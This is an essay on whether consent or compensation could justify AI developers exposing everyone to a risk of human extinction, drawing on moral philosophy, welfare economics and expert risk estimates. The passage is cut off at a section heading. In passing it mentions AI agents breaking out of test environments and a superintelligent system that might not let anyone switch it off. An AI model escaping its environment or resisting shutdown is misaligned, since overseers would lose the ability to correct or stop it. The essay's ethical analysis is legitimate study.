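# Can consent or compensation justify imposing a risk of human extinction from AI?

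## The problem of imposing a risk on everyone

Consent and compensation are the two usual justifications for exposing someone else to danger. A climber agrees to follow a guide onto a glacier, for example, and a mining company pays extra for work in the deeper shafts. Some of the researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could kill every human being. If they are right, a handful of companies are exposing about eight billion people to a risk of extinction. Almost none of those people have agreed to this risk, and nobody has paid them to bear it. Whether consent or compensation could ever justify such a risk is a question for moral philosophy, welfare economics and accident law, which developed to deal with smaller dangers.

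In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins by imagining a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, but with a 1% probability of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström takes it for granted that a sane passenger would say no.

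He then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which in August 2025 was about to release its model GPT-5. Altman was also weighing a benefit against a chance of killing people, but Häggström points to three differences. The passengers know the odds of the jump, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far greater with AI. The driver also asked the people at risk, which Altman did not. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. That seems right for the failure to ask, but it is less obvious for the stakes, because the possible benefits grow along with the danger. A technology that cured major diseases would offer each person much more than five minutes.

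Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everything on the planet. Before the first nuclear bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though the three who studied the problem most closely called further work "highly desirable". The project was secret, and its leaders went ahead with the test without asking anyone outside it.

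Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP at a summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026 that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (*AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing, but that none can do so alone because investors would dismiss them. Governments could stop all of them together, but three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported at the time that the Trump administration was trying to scrap most state-level rules on AI in the United States. Russell's comparison is inexact, because players of Russian roulette risk only their own lives,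 while a few people in the AI race are risking everyone's, including their own.

### How large the risk might be

Häggström sets out a fairly simple argument that AI could kill everyone. It is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking control of the world, and developers may do so soon. Unless they also give that machine goals compatible with human welfare, a task known as the alignment problem, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. People could also deliberately use powerful AI to cause harm, for instance by designing biological weapons.

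Some of the starkest estimates of this risk come from people inside AI companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high".

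Such figures are easy to misquote because they can cover outcomes short of extinction. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far short of extinction. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Labor politician Andrew Leigh cites a poll of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but the questions covered both extinction and a permanent, severe loss of human power.

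Many informed people think these estimates are far too high, or that they barely count as estimates. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The 2050 figure is at most a fifth of Hubinger's, even though it covers a longer period and what sounds like a looser category of disaster. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames careless design by developers for recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. That may explain those incidents, but Hubinger is worried about the more capable systems still to come.

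The psychologist Gary Marcus objects more specifically that even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would need some way of killing everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that he has never seen the pessimists treat that step with any sophistication. The economist Tim Harford doubts the practice of putting a figure on the risk, which Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes as making up a number. Other critics suspect that the companies' talk of extinction is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful.

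If LeCun is right, there is almost nothing to justify. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. But developers can use this defence only if they share LeCun's confidence. Those who believe the risk is 10% and carry on are, as far as they can tell, taking a 10% risk with other people's lives, and they need a justification for a risk that large.

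### What sets the case apart

Much of the thinking about imposed risk began with cases like a factory and its neighbours. Suppose the owner of a factory in a town of 10,000 people wants to expand it. In one version, the expansion produces extra smoke that kills one person on average. In another, it requires a storage tank with a one in 10,000 chance of exploding and killing the whole town, including the owner. Both versions give each neighbour a one in 10,000 chance of dying and cause one death on average.

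Still, the outcomes look very different. The smoke leaves survivors who can support the bereaved and close the factory. The tank poses a shared-fate risk, meaning that its bad outcome strikes either everyone at once or nobody. Extinction from AI is also a shared-fate risk, whereas road traffic is like the smoke. If each of eight billion people separately faced the taxi's 1% risk, about 80 million would die and more than 7.9 billion would live. If they all faced a single 1% risk together, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died and a 1% chance that everyone did.

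People also cannot opt out of an extinction-level risk from AI. A neighbour who fears the tank can move to another town, at some cost, and a taxi passenger can get out before the bridge, but a person who has never used a computer is as exposed to this risk as the engineers who build AI.

Then there is the permanence of the loss. Leigh expresses it with a standard formula from welfare economics, in which the value of the future, W, is

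W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

c_t is what people consume at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing they get from it, and e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later benefits, at a discount rate ρ. The integral adds all this up from now onwards, and E takes the average over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a recession lowers c_t for some years, but consumption can then recover. Extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, which removes all later wellbeing from the sum. Most safety rules for factories and aircraft came from learning from mistakes and trying again, which is impossible after extinction.

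How much that permanence matters depends partly on whether people who would otherwise have been born lose something by never existing, and philosophers disagree about this. But the questions of consent and compensation arise even if only people alive today count. Häggström has come to regard appeals to distant generations as "an impractical detour" when the threat is to everyone now living.

The gains and harms of ordinary pollution often fall on different people. A factory's customers, for example, may live far from its smoke. But the people whom AI endangers would also share in its benefits, such as new medicines. Leigh compares a technology of this kind to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. People might not share the benefits evenly, though. Leigh observes that firms and states capture much of the gain from frontier technologies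 while bearing only a fraction of the possible loss.

Finally, there is no record from which to calculate the probability of extinction. By contrast, Leigh gives the yearly chance of a house fire as about 1 in 300, a figure that rests on long records and lets insurers set a price. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people cannot assign probabilities the way an insurer does. LeCun and Hubinger disagree about a risk of this kind, and more uneventful years might not settle the matter, since the systems keep changing.

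### Tests of justification

A justification test is a condition for deciding whether one party may impose a risk on another. People may treat the condition as sufficient, meaning that the act is permissible if the condition is met, or as necessary, meaning that the act is wrong if it isn't. For example, someone might consider agreement sufficient but not necessary, and so think that the factory can build its tank if all 10,000 neighbours agree, and sometimes even if they don't all agree.

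Actual consent is informed permission that a person really gives, freely and with the power to refuse. The taxi driver was asking for this kind of consent. The factory owner would have it if every neighbour knew the odds of an explosion, could have stopped the tank by saying no, and said yes.

Hypothetical consent is permission that a person would give under specified conditions, whether or not they ever give it. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious patient. The factory owner might argue that any neighbour who understood the true odds, and what the expansion would do for jobs in the town, would agree to the tank. The argument depends heavily on the conditions specified, because a neighbour imagined as perfectly informed may decide differently from one imagined as merely reasonable.

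Suppose the tank would bring its owner $15 million, and each neighbour would accept $1,000, but no less, to live beside it. That minimum is the neighbour's willingness to accept, and it totals $10 million for the whole town. If the owner pays each neighbour $1,200, this is actual compensation. It costs $12 million, so the owner keeps $3 million, and each neighbour is $200 better off by their own estimate.

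| | Owner | Each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| No tank | no change | no change |
| Tank, with $1,200 paid to each neighbour | gains $3 million | gains $200 |
| Tank, with nothing paid | gains $15 million | loses the equivalent of $1,000 |

Economists call the paid version a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It does not require anyone's permission. On these figures, the owner could put $1,200 through every letterbox and build the tank without telling anyone, and it would still be a Pareto improvement.

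In the unpaid version, the neighbours lose $10 million, though the owner could have covered that loss from the $15 million gain and still come out ahead. Compensation is then only potential, but that is enough for the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never pay. The tank therefore passes whether or not the owner pays the neighbours.

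Each of these tests can give a different answer depending on when one applies it. A risk can be judged ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happens to them. Ex ante, each neighbour who takes the $1,200 prefers having the money and a one in 10,000 chance of death to having neither. Ex post, either the tank has held and everybody is $1,200 richer, or it has exploded and the 10,000 people who received the payment are dead. The figures in the table are all ex ante.

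The same split appears in the AI case. Before the outcome is known, each person alive faces a single prospect that combines better medicine and greater wealth with a disputed chance of being killed. Afterwards, either humanity is extinct or people have survived, some of them far richer than others.

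## What actual consent would require

Philosophers who ask whether the public has consented to a technology usually borrow medicine's rules for consent. According to *Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent to treatment is valid when a patient who is capable of deciding has heard the relevant facts, understands them and agrees voluntarily. She can refuse, and she can change her mind even after agreeing several times. If a capable adult refuses a substantial procedure, her doctors may not go ahead, even if all of them recommend it. For example, doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if the patient may die as a result.

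*Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) applies the idea of informed consent to engineered nanomaterials, whose health effects are uncertain. In the paper's simplified version, one party may introduce a risk if, and only if, the person who bears it has given informed consent. No AI developer has sought such consent from everyone alive. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Truthdig, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots. But suppose a developer made an honest attempt to get everyone's consent and had an unlimited budget to do it.

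### Information and understanding

A surgeon can usually tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, but an AI developer would have to admit that experts disagree widely about the risk and that nobody knows who is right. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* discusses deliberate changes to the climate, which would also affect everyone. He sees this kind of scientific ignorance as a serious obstacle to consent, and finds it unclear how any procedure could overcome it. Spruit and colleagues think people can consent despite uncertainty. Volunteers in clinical trials agree to take drugs whose side effects nobody fully knows, and they need an open discussion of the limits of that knowledge.

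Spruit and colleagues seem right about this. People can knowingly accept a gamble with unknown odds, as long as somebody tells them that the odds are unknown. It may be harder to find somebody they can trust to tell them this. A developer profits if they say yes, and its opponents can exaggerate too. *Do not accept*, a campaign website styled as terms and conditions, warns visitors that AI "will very likely kill everyone". It supports this claim with the same survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, but the researchers' median answer was no higher than 10%.

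Consent also requires people to understand what they have been told. The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that voters in the United States considered large-scale AI risks more likely and more harmful than experts did, and wanted slower development. So these voters do not seem to be overlooking the danger out of ignorance, and some might be more willing to accept it if they knew what the experts know. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) warns of "existential fatigue", in which overloaded people stop engaging with risks that seem remote. Someone in that state could read every disclosure and agree to the risk without having considered it.

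Medical ethicists disagree about how much a doctor must do for a patient who could follow a simple explanation but doesn't bother. Some think that a fair chance to understand is enough. On that view, a developer could meet the condition by providing a clear explanation in every language and somebody to answer questions, a huge but possible task. *Informed Consent* also describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because she has misunderstood the facts. Current practice still forbids her doctors to operate against her will. Misunderstanding can therefore invalidate consent without invalidating a refusal, so a developer could not set refusals aside because the people who refused were badly informed.

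### The power to refuse and to withdraw

Voluntary consent requires alternatives as well as freedom from threats. Spruit and colleagues write that "Reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives." Suppose one company asks everyone for permission while its rivals carry on regardless. A person who refuses faces nearly the same danger as before, and one who agrees has at most expressed a preference about who should endanger her. Refusal would make a real difference only if every developer able to cause the catastrophe abided by the answer, which would take the kind of coordination that Russell thinks only governments can provide.

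Desperation is less of a problem for valid consent. A woman with terminal cancer might accept a considerable risk of human extinction in exchange for a cure that only advanced AI could find in time. Her illness puts her under pressure, but the developer did not cause it, and doctors routinely accept consent from desperate patients.

Withdrawal looks much harder to arrange. When a volunteer leaves a drug trial, the researchers stop giving her the drug and the other volunteers continue. Nobody can leave an extinction-level risk that way, so one person's change of mind would have to stop the project for everyone, and it would have to come early enough to do so. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall every copy, and a superintelligent system that had already taken control might not let anyone switch it off. Consent would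 have to come before stopping becomes impossible, but nobody knows when that will be.

People would also have to be asked more than once. Wong points out that legitimate institutions can still make illegitimate decisions, so explicit consent seems to require people to agree to each decision as well as to the institution that makes it. For example, accepting the risk from one model does not mean accepting the risk from its successor.

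### People who cannot consent

Infants cannot consent, and neither can adults who are in a coma or have advanced dementia. Doctors rely instead on a proxy, or on instructions the patient left while still able to decide. Parents, for example, decide for a baby who needs heart surgery, and their decision carries authority because they are supposed to judge what is best for the child.

Parents could in principle decide for their children about AI, as they do about surgery, but they would have much more at stake themselves. A mother with terminal cancer may have little to lose from the gamble, while her healthy newborn could lose 80 years of life. If she decides for both of them, she may choose for the child based on her own prospects. Parents also disagree with each other, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would have to specify which parent's decision counts.

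Even after obtaining valid consent from all eight billion people alive, a developer would need proxy decisions for the roughly 130 million babies born each year, or more than 350,000 a day. Wong notes that people who do not exist yet cannot give explicit consent. Those who may never be born raise a separate problem.

### Whether using a chatbot counts

Some people think the public has already consented to this risk. Huge numbers of people have chosen to use AI systems, and many pay for them, which might amount to tacit consent, meaning agreement inferred from a person's actions. For example, a diner who orders a meal tacitly agrees to pay for it.

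This argument has some force for risks to the users themselves. Spruit and colleagues allow that buying a product containing nanomaterials may be a form of consent to its risk, though the quality of that consent depends on what the producer discloses. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice after reading a clear warning that it makes mistakes has probably accepted the chance of a wrong answer.

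Agreeing to use an AI product is not consent to a risk of extinction. A person who uses a chatbot to draft emails may not know that its maker also hopes to build superintelligence. Even if she does know, she would be just as exposed if she closed her account, so keeping it open reveals very little about whether she accepts the danger. Employers also require some people to use AI at work.

Poll results suggest that using AI is weak evidence of consent to its risks. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people probably belong to both groups, and they may wish that nobody were building the successors to the chatbots they use, much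 as a commuter can drive every day and want the government to build a railway.

Even if every AI user had consented to the risk, their consent would cover only users. Someone who has never touched a computer has done nothing that anyone could read as agreement. A defender of the argument could reply that paying customers fund the research and so can't object to it. A customer who knows what her subscription supports may share some of the blame for the risk, but that doesn't entitle her to authorise it on behalf of other people.

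Another version of the argument is that people who drive cars and take risky jobs for higher wages have perhaps implicitly accepted any technology with a similar level of risk. Wong objects that this assumes a single objective scale for comparing risks, and values that stay the same across settings and decades. It also gives a great deal of power to the experts who make the comparison, since they can announce what the public has agreed to without asking it. The comparison is especially weak for extinction, because no job or car journey carries a chance that everyone else will die too.

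### Hansson's veto argument

In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent is the wrong concept for decisions about groups, however good the information. A patient can veto her own operation by refusing consent. Giving the same power to everyone affected by an engineering project would let any one of them stop it, which Hansson considers unrealistic. The alternative is to consult people and then overrule some of them. But as Häggström quotes Hansson, that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so calling it informed consent would be misleading.

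Medicine can let patients veto their own treatment because the person who refuses bears the consequences. According to *Informed Consent*, this rule holds only when there is no severe danger to third parties. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood risks his own life, but other patients can still get transfusions. If one person could stop the development of AI, that refusal would also deny new treatments to millions of patients who wanted them. Consenting imposes on other people too, since it helps expose them to the risk.

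Hansson gave two further reasons. Planners often cannot say who belongs to the affected group, as when they site a factory whose smoke drifts. This objection has little weight when the risk is to all of humanity. The other reason seems more relevant to AI. Under informed consent, people accept or reject a proposal that somebody else has prepared, so they have no part in developing alternatives. If the public were asked only to accept or reject superintelligence, they could not choose slower development, for instance, or highly capable systems restricted to medical research.

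Hansson thought informed consent might work outside medicine between a company and individuals such as its customers and employees. An AI company could therefore obtain real consent from a user to the risks of its chatbot, or from an engineer to the hazards of a data centre, but it would still have no way to obtain humanity's consent.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

It is easy to calculate how demanding a universal veto would be. Suppose that a developer asks N people, and that each of them refuses with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

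P(all agree) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

If each of eight billion people has only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the expected number of refusals, Np, is 8, and the chance of unanimity is e^(−8), or about 0.03%.

| People asked | Chance that each one refuses | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 taxi passengers | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 10,000 neighbours of the tank | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 neighbours of the tank | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
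| 8 billion people | 1 in a billion | 0.03% |

For an even chance that everyone consents, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. People would surely refuse by accident more often than that.

The assumption of independence matters because real people influence one another. Suppose instead that the world consists of eight million communities of 1,000 people, and that the members of each community all give the same answer. If each community has a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance of unanimity rises to more than 99%. But if that chance is one in a million, unanimity falls back to 0.03%, and even one in a million is far lower than is realistic for real communities. If only 1% of the world's population refused, there would be 80 million vetoes.

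These figures don't depend on how dangerous the project is. A requirement to get everyone's permission would block a vaccine programme just as it would block a reckless experiment, though whether this discredits the requirement is a separate question.

### Holdouts

People may also refuse an offer they would be happy to accept, in order to get a better one. Suppose that 9,999 of the storage tank's 10,000 neighbours have signed for $1,200 each. The owner needs one more signature and has about $3 million of the gain left. The last neighbour would be satisfied with $1,000, but she can demand nearly all of the $3 million. Economists call someone who does this a strategic holdout.

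Each neighbour can see the advantage of signing last, so many may wait. If their demands average more than $1,500, the total exceeds $15 million and the owner gives up, even though every neighbour would have accepted $1,000. The owner could try to prevent this by offering everybody the same price and refusing to bargain, but that works only if the neighbours believe the owner would abandon a $15 million gain because one person said no.

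Requiring everyone's consent would give eight billion people a veto over a technology that could be worth trillions of dollars. Some would refuse because they did not want to die, and no payment would change their minds. Others would refuse so that they could name a price, and a developer could not reliably tell them apart from the sincere objectors they pretended to be. When landowners hold out on the route of a new railway, governments force them to sell at a price set by someone else. This solves the problem by requiring compensation instead of consent.

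### Replies to Hansson

In 2008, the philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to Hansson that informed consent need not always carry a veto. He thought a veto was appropriate for some group decisions, but that for the others, each person should have decision-making power in proportion to the interest they have at stake. He suggested it would be odd if an owner could veto the use of land that meant nothing to him when other people needed it to survive.

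Varelius' proposal works well for a factory, where the family next door has more at stake than a shareholder in another city. It gives less guidance about extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. It cannot give all of them a veto, because some people's lives may also depend on the project going ahead. The woman with cancer could die if it stops and her neighbour could die if it continues, so any decision would override one of them. If they both have a strong but limited say instead, the result is a kind of weighted vote, and the losers still bear a risk that they refused.

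Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, examines differences between the two fields other than the much-discussed one of scale. Patients mostly share their doctors' aim of health and have accepted the basic premises of medicine before they enter a clinic. People have no such agreement about the aims of technology. Opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts, for example, dismissed the new service as a luxury nobody needed. Asveld concludes that consent procedures for technology should allow much more debate than medical ones, including debate about whether to develop the technology at all. This partly answers Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals.

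But she also concludes that each individual should have less authority to decide. In medicine, experts estimate the size of a risk and the patient judges whether it is worth taking. Those two tasks are harder to separate with new technologies, because the estimates rest on disputed assumptions about how people will use a product and what might go wrong. Asveld therefore treats the public's contribution as valuable but not binding. This does not obviously follow, because if the experts' estimates depend partly on assumptions that science cannot settle, the experts also have a weaker claim to the final word. LeCun and Hubinger are both experts, and a member of the public who deferred to expertise would still have to choose between them. Asveld acknowledges that she takes the two practices as they are, and that respect for autonomy might require them to change.

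Wong agrees with Hansson that explicit consent is probably unworkable for a technology that affects the whole planet, but he calls it "an unwarranted leap" to conclude that a decision is illegitimate just because the people it affects did not make it directly. The demand for explicit consent appeals most to those who believe in participatory democracy, where legitimacy comes from everyone taking part. Those who prefer representative government may be satisfied if the public would endorse the institution that decides. Wong describes one approach that would fit the form of consent to the technology and to the political beliefs of the people affected. For AI, that means reconciling the political beliefs of the whole world, and he concedes that disagreement about such ideals is a problem even locally.

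Some developers accept that the public should have this kind of say. According to OpenAI, its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, told an audience that defining acceptable risk requires democratic input. Häggström also thinks companies need collective consent, even though individual consent is out of reach. But Wong separates a decision's legitimacy, the main subject of his paper, from the moral justification that those who impose a serious risk owe to each person who bears it. Someone who lost a fair vote on AI could accept that the vote was legitimate and still ask what entitles anyone to risk her life.

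## Whether a consent requirement would forbid too much

Taken as a general principle, the demand that nobody endanger a person's life without her permission would condemn a great deal of ordinary life. The objection runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent.
2. People who drive, fly or meet others while infectious impose a risk of death on people who have not consented.
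3. So driving, flying and meeting others while infectious are wrong.
4. That is absurd, so the principle in step 1 must be false.

Philosophers say that a principle like this "proves too much". Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right against risk would be absurd, because it would drastically restrict people's freedom and require them to remake modern society. He believes people have a qualified right, and tries to work out its limits.

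Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the objection to defend AI. He thinks people whose ethics rests on duties can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy, because their own everyday actions also put others at risk. They might run somebody over on the way to work, give a friend flu, or even catch a disease while playing outside that goes on to cause human extinction. Decker says that if they reply that the risk from AI is much larger, they have conceded consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally.

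The objection shows only that some risks are permissible without consent. People may brush against strangers on a crowded train without asking, but that doesn't mean a surgeon may operate on someone without asking. Non-consequentialists can also care about numbers. As D'Alessandro explains in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, many deontologists think it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but that it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

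Defenders of consent can therefore weaken step 1 by specifying which risks require permission. They can do this in several ways, but each has a drawback, and some would exempt AI as well as driving.

### Having children

The strict principle against imposing serious harm without consent also seems to imply anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children. D'Alessandro describes an argument for this view that the philosophers Shiffrin, Harrison and Singh have defended. Everyone who is born will suffer serious harms, including death, and nobody can consent to this beforehand. A couple who remain childless wrong nobody, since a person who never exists has no rights.

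If everyone obeyed such a rule, humanity would die out in about a century. People can consistently use the principle to oppose the risk of extinction even though following it could lead to extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, so it would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose to be childless. Other philosophers disagree. Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

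More awkwardly, a consent requirement implies that ordinary parents wrong their children, who cannot consent to being born. A defender of the requirement could reply that most people are glad to be alive, so parents may presume their children's agreement as a surgeon presumes an unconscious patient's. But developers could then presume the public's agreement to AI. The defender could instead require consent only for acts that might make someone worse off than before. This would excuse parents, because a child has no earlier condition that birth could worsen, but not developers, because people alive today have something to lose. However, the narrower requirement gives no reason against creating a child whose life will be miserable, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

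### How small the risk is

A ban on imposing any risk of extinction would forbid even crossing a street. Häggström thinks that whenever he crosses one, his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is greater than one in 10³⁰. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped start the First World War. The simplest way to permit ordinary activities is to exempt risks this small.

It is much harder to say where the exemption should stop. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, found it difficult to imagine a principled answer. In the natural rights tradition he worked in, stealing even a penny violates its owner's rights. Since that tradition sets no minimum size for certain harms, it offers no obvious way to set a minimum for merely possible ones. Still, a limit can be worth having even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are.

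If the more worried experts are right, a rule that requires consent only above a certain level of risk could cover AI but not driving. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Hubinger's figure for AI, more than 10% within a decade, is over 1% a year, at least 70 times as high. The two risks would be equal for an average person if AI had about a 0.14% chance of causing extinction over the decade. Someone who accepts today's traffic and puts the risk from AI below 0.14% would need a reason other than the size of the risk to each person to object to AI.

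Small risks also accumulate. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every rival's models too. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that people must refuse all such gambles from now on, because anyone who can be persuaded once can be persuaded again until one of the gambles ends in extinction.

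That conclusion assumes that risky releases continue and that their risks do not shrink quickly. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one was half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would stay below 4% however many there were. A reader of the essay also suggested that success with AI might bring lasting safety and so end the series of risks. But the essay does show that a threshold has to cover a whole programme of development, because a company could otherwise divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

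### How bad the harm is

Nozick also considers a threshold that falls as the harm gets worse. An act would violate a person's rights if

p × h ≥ v

where p is the probability of harm to that person, h is how bad the harm would be for them, and v is a fixed limit. This would let people go out with a mild cold while forbidding an equal chance of killing someone.

The formula does less to distinguish AI from driving, because h measures the harm to one person. In the factory example, a neighbour loses her life whether the smoke kills her or the tank explodes. The other 9,999 deaths count towards her h only if they make the outcome worse for her, which they probably do to some extent. In an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader observed that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. A road accident usually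 leaves the victim's children alive, whereas extinction would kill them too.

Adding up the harm to everybody gives much larger numbers. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, since theorists disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Road traffic kills about 150 times as many people every year. Anyone who accepts traffic but rejects a one in a million risk of extinction must think that losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number separately. That view is reasonable, but it depends on more than any one person's right not to be endangered.

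### Whether anyone can control it

Steigleder tries to sort risks without a numerical cutoff. He asks whether a general ban on a risk would too severely restrict the people who impose it, or whether general permission would leave everyone else too exposed. He calls risks of the first type "F-risks", for freedom, and thinks people may normally impose them. The rest are "W-risks", for well-being, which nobody may impose without a special justification.

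A cold is usually an F-risk because the illness is fairly mild compared with the burden of isolating everyone who has one. Driving can kill, but Steigleder still counts it as an F-risk when the driver pays attention and follows the traffic rules, because such a driver can be sufficiently certain of not hitting a pedestrian who follows them too. If the driver looks at a phone, the risk becomes a W-risk.

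Steigleder does not discuss AI, but superintelligence would fall into his second category because nobody has shown how to control such a system. He also counts any risk of mass catastrophe as a W-risk, even if it appears controllable. His view seems to match how people judge strangers who endanger them, since they forgive a careful driver much more readily than a reckless one.

However, "sufficiently certain" still requires a threshold. Careful drivers sometimes kill people when a tyre bursts, and someone has to decide what rate of such deaths is too high. Steigleder admits that his treatment of driving is controversial. He also counts the health damage from exhaust fumes as a W-risk, because the fumes of many cars together cause serious illness. He proposes regulation because a total ban on cars would probably go further than necessary.

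### Mutual risk and the chance to opt out

Another possible defence of driving is that drivers endanger one another. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to a system that let them impose "normal" risks of death on each other. Each person would accept some danger from other people's activities in exchange for the freedom to pursue their own.

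This works well for two motorists, but less well for people who never drive. Steigleder objects that it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Nozick's example is children, who may die from risks other people impose before they have had any comparable benefit. He adds that it hardly helps to say every adult was once a child, or that those who survive will grow up to endanger other children.

With AI, there is almost no such exchange of risks. A farmer in Malawi does not impose any risk on Sam Altman that resembles the one he may be imposing on her. Altman would also die in an extinction, but he and the farmer would be sharing a risk rather than exchanging risks. A drunk driver's passengers can object to the danger he puts them in even though he is risking his own life too.

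The chance to opt out separates ordinary risks from AI risk less sharply than it first appears to. Airline passengers choose to fly, but people living under the flight path did not choose to have aircraft overhead. Avoiding all traffic would mean giving up most jobs, schools and friendships. Driving therefore fails a consent requirement if opting out has to be easy, but passes if opting out only has to be possible, because a determined person could move to an island without cars. AI fails under both versions because human extinction would also kill the people on the island.

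### Benefit to the people exposed

Pedestrians gain from motor traffic even if they never drive, because lorries bring their food and ambulances take them to hospital. Steigleder allows a society to impose W-risks permanently if doing so is the only way to prevent greater risks, a condition he calls "normative inevitability". The practice must leave each person's rights better protected overall, and the community must support anyone the practice harms. His example is criminal courts, which sometimes convict innocent people, but everyone would be in greater danger without them.

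Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death from AI in exchange for immortality, since people already take daily risks for smaller pleasures. Even if he is right about most people, it would be hard for AI to meet Steigleder's conditions. A healthy newborn might be safer without AI, and Steigleder does not allow a society to endanger some people merely to reduce other people's risks. After an extinction, there would also be no community left to support the victims.

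AI may not be the only route to longer lives. Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it neglected alternatives such as ordinary research on ageing. Bostrom replied that progress in such research would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but that it had been slow so far.

Steigleder also allows people to impose risks in emergencies, within narrow limits. He imagines a parent racing a badly injured child to hospital, and is inclined to think the parent may speed only while still able to control the extra danger. He accepts that a very good chance of saving lives might justify a smaller risk to others, but only in exceptional situations. Illness and ageing are not exceptional, since they kill people every day, so they could not justify a permanent practice of endangering everyone.

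The best reason to think that some risks don't need consent is probably that the people exposed to them benefit. This is a problem for defenders of consent because it may make consent matter very little. If a large enough benefit makes permission unnecessary, the main question about AI is whether people gain from it, and asking them is just one way to find out.

### Nuclear deterrence and dangerous viruses

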